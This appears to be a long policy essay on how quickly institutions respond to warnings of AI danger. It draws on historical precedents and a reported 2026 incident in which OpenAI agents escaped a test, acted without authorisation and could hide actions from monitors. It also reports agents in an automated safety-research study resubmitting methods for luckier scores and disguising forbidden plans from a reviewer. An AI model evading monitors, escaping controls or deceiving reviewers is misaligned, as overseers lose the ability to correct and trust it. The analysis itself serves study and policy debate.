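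Outsiders can't easily judge how much safer OpenAI now is. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The article also says OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

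Pressure also came from inside the industry, including an employees' letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. At the end of September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord, which is voluntary, covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

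The accord had no published timetable for its main controls until early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates agreed on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have completed a board committee review of its compliance with the accord. If the companies meet these dates, the controls will be in place about six months after the breach became public. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and none faces a legal penalty for missing a date.

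### What governments did

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the largest AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In late November it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

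The bill might not have covered the event that prompted it, even if Congress had passed it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The agents at OpenAI were taking a test, and the main model was an unreleased prototype. The bill would also give developers 15 days to report an incident, whereas OpenAI told the public one day after it made the connection. A law written within days of a warning can easily miss what went wrong, so there is reason to draft one beforehand.

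Other bills moved slowly as well. Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), but he has resisted rules that might slow the industry.

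The November elections may change this. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An exit poll found that AI and data centres mattered a lot to more than half of voters. More than two dozen House members have formed a group whose plans include responding rapidly when AI systems malfunction. A reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI, would expand incident reporting and require disclosure when AI systems help to build new ones.

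The president can still veto a bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone voted, a united Democratic party would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* found no consensus among lawmakers in early December on the core of a federal law, including whether it should override state laws. The public seems readier, since 64 percent of Americans told pollsters in September that AI was developing too fast.

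States have done more. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about five weeks after the disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Several states also jointly demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs of the escape, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

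California is seeking up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations quite differently. The more important request is for an order compelling OpenAI to remedy the alleged danger. The order would be binding and would rest on general laws that needed no new vote.

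Some states already had binding AI rules or had scheduled them. According to Tam's business guide *United States*, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and makes large developers report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The breach had led to no new federal law by early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure.

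### How the delays compare

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Report | First costly step | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, theory | two chemists | June 1974 | some firms drop CFC sprays, 1975 | US spray-can ban, 1978 |
| Ozone, hole | three scientists | May 1985 | unclear, since talks were already under way | Montreal Protocol, signed 1987 |
| Asteroid search | one NASA workshop | 1992 | NASA search goal, 1998 | Act of Congress, 2005, long underfunded |
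| 2024 YR4 | survey and orbit teams | January 2025 | telescope time, within weeks | none needed |
| COVID-19 | a few dozen editors, WHO staff | 30–31 December 2019 | Taiwan's checks, 31 December | Wuhan lockdown, 23 January 2020 |
| Hugging Face breach | security staff at two firms | 16–21 July 2026 | OpenAI stops the model, 25 July | no new federal law by early December 2026 |

A ranges from a day to 13 years, depending on the case and on what counts as action. The quick steps were mostly cheap or reversible, and the people who took them often already had the authority and a procedure to follow. Action took years when it meant lasting costs for an industry or a large new budget. COVID-19 is a partial exception, since some governments accepted enormous costs within weeks, though many did so only once hospitals were filling up.

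Four cases can't show how often warnings work. People remember these because the threat was real or the story was dramatic, and nobody keeps a list of correct reports that everyone ignored. But the cases do show that people sometimes act in time. The Montreal Protocol prevented most of the damage that CFCs could have done, so Yudkowsky's expectation that people will act too late to help much is wrong as a general rule. The cases also show that a warning doesn't guarantee action, contrary to what Hanson's short comment assumes. Every government had the COVID-19 alert in January 2020, and OpenAI's staff had theirs two weeks before the break-in.

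As in the ozone case, a few companies make the dangerous product, which should make agreement easier. But DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and AI companies have no comparable substitute for more capable models. The ozone negotiators also had a theory that linked the product to the harm, while experts still disagree about what the Hugging Face breach implies for more capable systems. If a single company can stop the threat by switching off a model, days or weeks may be a reasonable estimate for A. If the response needs a new federal law or a treaty, two or three years is a fairly hopeful estimate, and that is longer than the whole warning period on the most alarmed forecasters' timelines.

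## Whether work can be scaled up quickly after a warning

If a government takes two or three years to decide, much of the warning time may be gone before the work begins. Waiting then makes sense only if money and people can make the response time, R, very short. A 2019 claim, very probably Hanson's, is that total resources matter more than time. This is true of some kinds of work but not others, and most large jobs include both.

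### Work that divides and work that doesn't

A thousand people can label a million photographs in about a thousandth of the time one person needs, because no label depends on another. Sequential work, which has what Ord calls serial depth, can't be divided this way.

Suppose a job takes 100 worker-years, and one worker has to spend four years on a sequential core before anyone can start the rest. If the other 96 worker-years divide perfectly among *N* workers, the job takes

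**T = 4 + 96/N years.**

Ten workers need 13.6 years, a hundred need just under 5, and a thousand need 4.1. The first tenfold increase in staff saves almost nine years, and the next saves about ten months.

By the same formula, early work on the core is worth most. If a hundred people will join after the warning, one worker-year spent on the core beforehand shortens R by a full year, while one spent on the divisible part shortens it by less than four days. A few early researchers could therefore make a large difference if they can tell which steps belong to the core.

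The formula also assumes that extra workers need no training or management. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The people who were making progress have to teach the newcomers, and dividing the work again wastes some of what the team has already done. The number of pairs of people who may need to coordinate also grows, from 45 in a team of ten to 4,950 in a team of a hundred. Brooks admitted that his law was a great oversimplification.

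For example, suppose five programmers have ten worker-months of work left, which would take them two months. Their manager adds five newcomers, who spend those two months learning the project and each take up 40 percent of an experienced programmer's time. After two months the team has done six worker-months of work instead of ten, and all ten people need another 12 days to finish. But if 30 worker-months had been left, the newcomers would have cut the time from six months to about four and a half. Brooks's law applies mostly to hiring near the deadline, so it matters less for a response that lasts five years.

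Research may be harder to speed up than programming. One reader in the *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* thread wrote that various sciences had received a thousand times the resources without progressing a thousand times as fast. Possible reasons are that the easy discoveries are gone, that most progress comes from a few very talented people, or that researchers can't find one another's best work. Another reader guessed that a software team's output grows with the logarithm of its size, so going from 10 programmers to 100 would only double it.

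The same reader saw an exception. If a problem needs one breakthrough that a small team could make, ten independent teams should find it about ten times as fast as one. This is probably the best argument for a late increase in AI safety funding. But the speedup depends on the teams trying different things, and ten teams that have read the same papers may fail for the same reason.

### What money bought in the COVID-19 vaccines

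Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. According to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*, Moderna's vaccine entered its first American trial 64 days later, and the final phase of trials began on 27 July. By the end of December, Britain had authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and the United States had authorised both vaccines. *The Critical Contribution of Pseudouridine to mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that medical experts had mostly expected a vaccine to take at least 12 to 18 months, and that some thought even that was very optimistic.

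COVID-19 vaccines were expected to take a long time because the steps normally follow one another: laboratory and animal tests, three phases of human trials, regulatory review, and mass production. In 2020 companies overlapped some of these steps. They made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, largely because governments took on much of the financial risk. Ramachandran (2023), in *If Left Unchecked*, puts American public funding for developing and producing Moderna's vaccine in the billions of dollars. One government agency alone provided nearly $1 billion, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*.

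Money also shortened the trials. A vaccine trial can produce a result once enough participants have caught the disease, so doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the wait. Moderna's final trial had 30,420 participants. But extra volunteers could not shorten the four weeks between the two doses. The American regulator also wanted at least half the participants to have been observed for two months after the second dose.

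The companies started with methods that had taken decades to develop. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for building a protein, in this case the spike on the virus's surface. Researchers began exploring mRNA as a treatment in the 1990s, according to *Breaking the mold with RNA*, but it broke down quickly and provoked strong immune reactions. *Advances in molecular adjuvants for nucleic acid vaccines* describes how researchers solved these problems. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that slightly altering the building blocks of mRNA reduced the immune reaction and made cells produce more protein. Others developed tiny fat particles that carry RNA into cells, and regulators approved the first RNA drug delivered this way in 2018.

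The spike also caused difficulty because it changes shape when the virus enters a cell. Vaccine designers held it in its original shape with two mutations from research on MERS, according to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*.

| Step | When people did it | Could money in 2020 have replaced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making mRNA safe and effective in the body | 1990s to 2010s | almost certainly not |
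| Developing particles to deliver it | up to 2018 | almost certainly not |
| Testing other mRNA vaccines in people | before 2020 | only with a long delay |
| Stabilising a coronavirus spike | after MERS appeared in 2012 | perhaps, with some delay |
| Recruiting volunteers and making doses | 2020 | yes |
| Waiting between doses and watching for side effects | 2020 | no |

The right-hand column is a judgement, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2020 without the earlier research. The closest thing to a test is Okuyama's (2022) comparison, in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, of the two successful developers, BioNTech and Moderna, with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly. He found that BioNTech and Moderna were better prepared because they had spent years on the technology and on trials against other diseases. Government support also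 helped, and we can't separate the effects of the two causes from a single comparison.

Hanson could fairly point out that few of the people who developed mRNA technology were preparing for a pandemic. Most of the early work was ordinary medical research, and ordinary AI research might likewise produce much of what a late safety effort would need. The stabilised spike is a better precedent for his critics, because scientists studied coronavirus proteins partly out of concern about future outbreaks. But those scientists could study SARS and MERS, which were smaller versions of the threat. Researchers who worry about superintelligence don't yet have such an example, although they can look in present systems for early forms of the behaviour they fear.

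### How fast the AI safety field can grow

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on related subjects such as policy, counting part-time workers as fractions. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. He estimated annual growth at 21 percent for technical workers and about 30 percent for the others. At 21 percent, the number of technical workers doubles in a little over three and a half years. If those rates have continued, the field had roughly 750 technical and 700 other workers by the end of 2026.

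These totals are probably too low. McAleese counted people from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. A reader who noticed that he kept revising past years upwards suggested that he was missing a third to a half of the field. McAleese counted about 25 people at OpenAI, 15 of them technical, whereas Mentat's summary of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives around 200. Olson may be using a much wider definition of safety work. According to Mentat, she found about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies, or 3.4 percent.

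More money after a warning might not speed up this growth much. In late 2025 MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them, even at organisations with money to hire. Three-month fellowships were often too short to show who could work independently. MATS depends on donations for this kind of training, so it has an interest in the result, but complaints about a shortage of supervisors are common.

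It is less clear how long a newcomer takes to become productive, and there seems to be no systematic estimate. In *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, an independent researcher describes spending eight months on a first paper accepted by a workshop, including four months writing and submitting it. Of about a dozen of the researcher's friends who took the same introductory course, very few had published peer-reviewed safety research. Someone with years of machine learning experience might need only a few months, but learning to choose good research questions and supervise others probably takes years.

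Suppose the field has 25 people who can supervise, each can train three newcomers at a time, and training a newcomer to supervise takes two years. There will be 100 supervisors after two years and 400 after four, however much money arrives. If field-builders had already raised the number to 100 before the warning, the field would reach 400 two years sooner. (The figures are invented, and in practice many newcomers would leave or never want to supervise.)

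AI companies can add safety staff much faster by moving their own employees. MATS reports that companies already fill many safety engineering jobs from their existing staff, who know the systems. If a tenth of the non-safety employees in Olson's count moved to safety, the four companies would have nearly four times as many safety staff. Those who moved would need some training, and not all of them are engineers, but they could start within weeks. This supports Hanson's view, though companies would have to give up some of the work that earns them money.

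### Automated safety researchers

AI systems could supply labour even faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a researcher on ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and giving in to tricks that get round safeguards. Their project was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme.

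For each fault, four AI agents first reviewed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to train the fault out of a small model. Each agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results.

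The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

**share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).**

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests. This mean is zero if a method fails to improve the score on even one test. The researchers rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

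The agents found improvements for all ten faults. For each one, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the faults in longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven faults that people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each researcher received $150 an hour.

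The comparison was uneven because the people had one attempt and could not see how it scored. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. If measurement error typically moves a score by three points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about eight points better than it is. The tests on unseen questions give some assurance that the methods work, but not that they beat the human proposals by as much as the scores suggest.

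In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65 percent on an audit of the same ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. Developers would need to repeat this for each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. However, the early version had already had some safety training, and the audit covered only those ten faults.

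The agents also relied heavily on earlier human research. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods built on an approach that people published in 2023. Removing the literature review lowered the score on flattery from 29 to 21 percent, though in only a single run. AI labour added late may therefore resemble the vaccine effort of 2020, which moved quickly because earlier researchers had worked out the basic methods.

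### What developers would have to trust

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues chose problems that automatic tests can score. They dropped "Reliably" from the title when they revised the paper, which made it a more exact description of the result. They warn that agents have no test score to improve if a fault is new or too rare for anyone to have built a test.

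They also expect harder faults to take longer to test, because some may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. In the main experiment, five agents tried about 150 methods in two days, or roughly 30 each. If each trial took three days, 30 trials in a row would take three months. More agents could run more trials at once, but any trial that depends on the previous one's result would still have to wait for it.

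Developers would also have to trust the agents' honesty. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly, agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The paper reports no method that came from these attempts. The researchers say their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so we can infer little from the low rate about a more capable agent that did try hard.

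Honest agents can also make mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Much safety research can't be tested automatically and is hard even for experts to judge. A developer might release a dangerous system because it wrongly believed the problem was solved, which could be worse than knowing no solution existed.

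One way to reduce this danger is to use AI first where people can check the results. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes having automated researchers run many experiments on methods for evaluating AI work, including ways to detect systems that pursue hidden goals. This seems sensible, but people still have to decide when the improved methods are good enough to trust. If a five-year response consists of four years of research and one year of human checking, AI that does the research ten times as fast reduces R to 1.4 years, and no further speedup in research can reduce it below one year.

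AI labour can also shorten the warning. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the same tools speed up AI development. In the earlier invented example, a ten-year warning left two years to spare. If AI doubles the speed of both development and safety research, the warning falls to five years and the response to two and a half. Recognition and decision still take three years unless people speed those up as well, so the response would finish six months too late.

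### Which work can wait

Removing faults that someone can already measure seems to be the easiest work to scale up late. Agents did this in days at low cost, and they will probably improve. Running established tests on more models and protecting computer systems from theft are also fairly easy to expand, since money can buy computing power and companies can reassign engineers. Hanson's claim about resources is more plausible for this work than it was in 2019, and donors have less reason to pay for much of it years in advance.

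Training people to supervise research is much harder to rush, as is observing how AI systems behave over months. Theoretical work may also be slow, and Dai's philosophical problems would be the extreme case if safety depends on solving them. Automated researchers might speed up such work, but someone has to know how to check their answers first. Developing those checks is also research, and it may involve many steps that must be done in order, so it is a good candidate for work before the warning.

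The early work also includes building tests for newly discovered faults, which watchers are well placed to do. A watcher who finds a dangerous behaviour and builds a reliable test for it shortens the recognition delay, D, because others can confirm the report more quickly. The test also shortens R by giving automated researchers something to work on.

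## What too much and too little tracking cost

A tracking effort can be too large, because the people who build tests and follow the signs of AGI could be doing other useful work. Too much public alarm is a separate problem, and it doesn't depend on the number of watchers. One person with a large audience can frighten millions, and the US National Weather Service could double its staff without issuing more tornado warnings.

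### The price of extra watchers

METR, Epoch AI and the British and American government testers together spend about $120 million a year and employ about 180 people, which is roughly $670,000 per person, including computing and other costs. At that rate, doubling the roughly 65 people who track progress towards AGI would cost a little over $40 million a year, which is a lot for a charity but very little for a large government.

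The lost work may matter more than the money. Many good watchers could also supervise safety research, and the field is short of supervisors. In the earlier invented example, 25 supervisors trained others, and after four years there were 400. If five of the 25 had become watchers instead, there would have been only 320. The field would lose much less supervision if it recruited watchers from other subjects, such as statistics.

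Hanson isn't very worried about errors of this size. He told AI Impacts that universities distribute people among topics inefficiently, so having somewhat too many researchers on AI risk wouldn't be unusual. He was more concerned that AI risk takes attention from other possible futures, and that years of public alarm might make a later warning less credible.

### Crying wolf

Hanson's main comparison is with space colonisation. He said enthusiasts had claimed for fifty years that its time had come, and had been wrong throughout. He expected them to be wrong for another fifty. When the time does come, people may wait too long because they have heard the claim so often. He thought AI had the same problem, since some people had been saying for seventy years or more that the robots were about to arrive.

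Hanson doesn't object to every warning that turns out to be unnecessary. An engineer who says that a pipe in a nuclear plant could break and should be fixed loses no credibility if the pipe holds, but one who says it will break soon does. One of the interviewers pointed out that most people in AI safety officially claim only a small chance of disaster, and asked how they could get this across. Hanson replied that he wished for 100 experts without the 100,000 fans. He granted that the fans had helped bring in money and attention, but said nobody could control what they claimed.

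In 2023, when many prominent AI scientists and executives were warning that AI could cause human extinction, a writer in the effective altruism movement worried that the campaign had succeeded too soon. The writer thought AI capable of such harm was probably more than ten years away, and feared that the politicians who had taken up the issue might look silly by 2028, just as the most dangerous period was beginning. They advised people to say openly that they didn't know when such AI would arrive and that it could well be decades away, and to explain why work should start anyway.

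One reader replied that few people would think the alarm had been foolish, because AI would keep doing impressive things. The writer called this a strong counterargument. Another reader expected people to enjoy AI that was useful and seemed harmless, and to conclude that the alarmists had cried wolf. So far most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but it isn't 2028 yet. Someone who dislikes the pace of AI may also still ignore a particular warning about it.

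### False tornado warnings

Tornadoes offer a better test of Hanson's worry, because false alarms are common and the Weather Service counts them. It measures the false-alarm ratio, which is

**warnings with no tornado / all tornado warnings.**

In the United States the ratio is about 75 percent.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. After adjusting for other differences between the storms, it found that a ratio one standard deviation higher raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent, which is a large effect. The study counted only casualties, so it does not show whether people ignored the warnings.

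For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a real storm what they had done. In counties where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18 percent lower. If 60 percent of people would otherwise have acted, about 55 percent would act in a county with the higher ratio.

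Yet people didn't seem to know how often the warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although the true ratio in most areas was above 50 percent. Their ratings weren't related to the true ratio after the researchers controlled for other factors. People may learn from false alarms without being able to say how many there were, or the counties may differ in some way that the researchers didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues asked readers to treat the result with caution.

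A larger study found no such effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states. A county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the average ratio in their counties was already 87 or 88 percent, and about 30 percent of them lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a fairly reliable service becomes unreliable.

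False alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings somewhat, but people still respond even though three out of four warnings are false. A warning about AGI differs in ways that could make this effect stronger or weaker. People can shelter from a tornado for an hour with little disruption, and they get many chances to learn how reliable the warnings are. A government asked to halt AI development would give up much more and would have hardly any earlier warnings to judge by.

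Staying quiet can also damage watchers' reputation. Research by Ripberger and colleagues, cited by both survey teams, found that missed tornadoes lowered trust in the Weather Service too. Simmons and Sutter estimated that longer notice and fewer false alarms save about the same number of lives, so the service could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other. Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. This reduces false alarms, but forecasters miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

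The people who respond to a warning bear most of its direct cost. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that each year between 1996 and 2004, Americans spent 234 million hours under tornado warnings, time worth $2.7 billion. If false warnings lasted as long and covered as many people as correct ones, they accounted for about $2 billion of this. Forecasters at the time warned whole counties, including many people far from the storm, so more precise warnings could have saved much of that time.

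### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a new influenza virus, similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider account of the government's response. David Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time and lost his job afterwards, so he is not a neutral judge.

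Officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs, had just finished the next season's supply. They usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, and if they did, they could not start again for several months. The CDC recommended vaccinating the whole population, arguing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford agreed.

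The campaign had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Doctors then found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December. Later estimates put the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all.

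The loss of trust is harder to measure. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a description of "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". This is plausible, but a general remark is weaker evidence than the tornado studies. Some of the damage had little to do with the false alarm. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims, which made people think something was wrong with it. Newspapers also reported the program's cost as $1.9 billion, because Congress had put its funding into a larger spending bill.

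The watchers did well. They identified a new strain within weeks of the outbreak and correctly reported that it could pass from person to person. The harm came from the decision to vaccinate everyone before anyone had found the virus spreading outside the base. One member of the CDC's advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine and store it, which would have cost nearly as much but avoided the side effects unless a pandemic began. Officials feared that if they waited, influenza would spread faster than they could vaccinate people, and they may have been right.

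Sencer and Millar still think it was right to risk overreacting, but they also concluded that the campaign became harder to change or stop because it was a presidential initiative. Both lessons could apply to responding to an early and doubtful sign of dangerous AI. Preparations that people can store or reverse need less evidence than measures that harm someone at once, and it helps to decide beforehand what would end the response.

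### When nobody passes the sign on

When there is too little tracking, nobody may be looking for signs of a threat, or the people who see them may have no one to tell. *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?* (Aatresh and Lipsitch, 2025) describes an example from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. During a 1998 outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, investigators found local records of more than 50 earlier cases that may have been the same disease. Villagers and health workers already knew it as the haemorrhagic syndrome of Durba and associated it with mining, but for years nobody had reported it internationally.

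In other cases the watchers had the evidence but misread it, as NASA's team did with the low ozone readings and OpenAI's staff did with the alarm in June 2026. Extra watchers would have helped in the Congo only if they had been in contact with the mining area. At OpenAI, somebody with the authority and knowledge to stop the test might have helped more than another person watching the monitor.

### The closure of PREDICT

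A tracking effort can also lose its people between crises. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched PREDICT in 2009, after a bird flu scare, to find dangerous animal viruses before they spread among people. According to KFF's *U.S. Government Shutting Down USAID's Predict Program*, the program cost about $207 million over ten years. It collected viruses, supported 60 foreign laboratories and trained 6,000 to 7,000 people.

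PREDICT's funding ran out on 30 September 2019. Field work stopped, and the organisations involved laid off dozens of scientists and analysts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration ended pandemic early-warning program to detect coronaviruses* (2020). USAID allowed six more months for final reports but gave no new money. Its spokesman said PREDICT had accounted for less than a fifth of the agency's global health security spending, and USAID was planning a successor.

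Senator Angus King wrote to USAID in November 2019 that closing PREDICT before its replacement was ready could leave the country worse prepared. USAID replied that the closure would go ahead. CNN's *Trump administration shuttered pandemic monitoring program, then scrambled to extend it* (2020) found that the reply was dated 31 December 2019, the day China reported the first cases of an unknown illness in Wuhan to the World Health Organization. In January the remaining staff used leftover funds to go to several countries and help with testing. A six-month emergency grant of $2.26 million began on 1 April, at a yearly rate of about a fifth of PREDICT's earlier average funding.

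The evidence doesn't support blaming PREDICT's closure for the pandemic. In ten years the program took more than 500,000 samples, mostly from over 70,000 animals, and found hundreds of new viruses. Aatresh and Lipsitch report that only one of these was a new species known to cause disease in people, and that researchers found it while helping to investigate a human outbreak. At that rate, if PREDICT had stayed open, its chance of making another such discovery in the last three months of 2019 would have been between 2 and 3 percent. It would also have had to find the right virus, and somebody would have had to act on the finding.

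PREDICT's designer, Dennis Carroll, conceded that the programme could not accurately predict the next outbreak, according to Reason's *USAID-Funded Pandemic Research Failed To Spot COVID or Ensure Chinese Transparency* (2025). He still thought it could show where one was most likely. Doctors in Wuhan noticed COVID without PREDICT, and the first alerts reached other countries within days.

The closure can fairly be blamed for a smaller harm. Experienced people had already lost their jobs when governments most needed help with testing, and the emergency money arrived more than two months after the first American case. The loss was only partial, because staff at the foreign laboratories kept their training. Jonna Mazet, who had directed PREDICT, said that scientists it trained in Rwanda prompted early social distancing there. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but laboratories that PREDICT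 supported in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were also testing for the virus by April.

The programme may also have focused too much on the wrong form of the threat. Aatresh and Lipsitch found that scientists had discovered only 11 of about 250 human viruses in animals, or in the insects that carry them, before those viruses caused outbreaks in people. One was Zika, which scientists have known about since 1947 but which still has no licensed vaccine. *Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics* suggests testing people who work with animals, since a virus found in a worker's nose or throat has already reached a human. A group tracking AI could make a similar mistake by measuring one ability very carefully while the danger develops elsewhere.

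Funding tends to follow the latest crisis. A PREDICT scientist told CNN that it was always easy to get support from Congress after a huge epidemic, but hard between epidemics. Five years after COVID-19, the Brown University School of Public Health (2025) again described budget cuts and a loss of experts at the main American health agencies. A small, steady budget would avoid some of these cuts and losses. If a group needs two years to recruit and train new watchers, closing it for one year leaves a gap of about three years.

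### Why the two errors are rarely equal

Employing too many watchers wastes at most their budget and the other work they could have done. Missing a threat can lead to all the harm that a warning would have prevented. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed about 100,000 Americans, far more than the 1976 vaccination campaign injured. For AI the difference could be much larger, so it makes sense to employ some watchers who will probably never see the threat they are looking for.

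The harm from too little tracking includes only what more tracking could have prevented. The damage done by COVID-19 does not count as harm from closing PREDICT, because the programme would probably not have stopped the pandemic. The comparison also supports watching for threats more than it supports alarming the public, since a false alarm that stopped useful AI for years could do great harm.

Hanson also doubts that AI is as exceptional a danger as its critics claim. He told AI Impacts that human descendants might also develop values very different from ours, so avoiding a bad AI future would not guarantee a good one. In his view, this makes a missed warning somewhat less harmful, although a dangerous AI might still kill people.

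People are likely to undervalue watchers because most of the threats they follow won't arrive. Suppose a government assigns one group to each of 20 independent threats, and each threat has a 5 percent chance of occurring in the next 30 years. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one occurs (1 − 0.95²⁰), but on average 19 of the 20 groups will have watched for something that never came. Nobody could have known at the start which groups to leave out. Those groups are also useful when they report that a threat isn't near, because others can then spend their time and money elsewhere. People may also undervalue a group whose warning helped prevent a disaster, because the threat may later look as if it was never real.

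Much of the public can probably accept this. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that turned out to be wrong, and 35 percent described one that nobody should have given. A fair judge of a tracking effort would make the same distinction and also ask whether the watchers would have noticed the threat if it had come. The influenza watchers of 1976 easily pass that test even though the pandemic they were watching for never came, while PREDICT, which searched for unknown viruses before a pandemic that did come, mostly fails it.

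## How to work out the number of watchers

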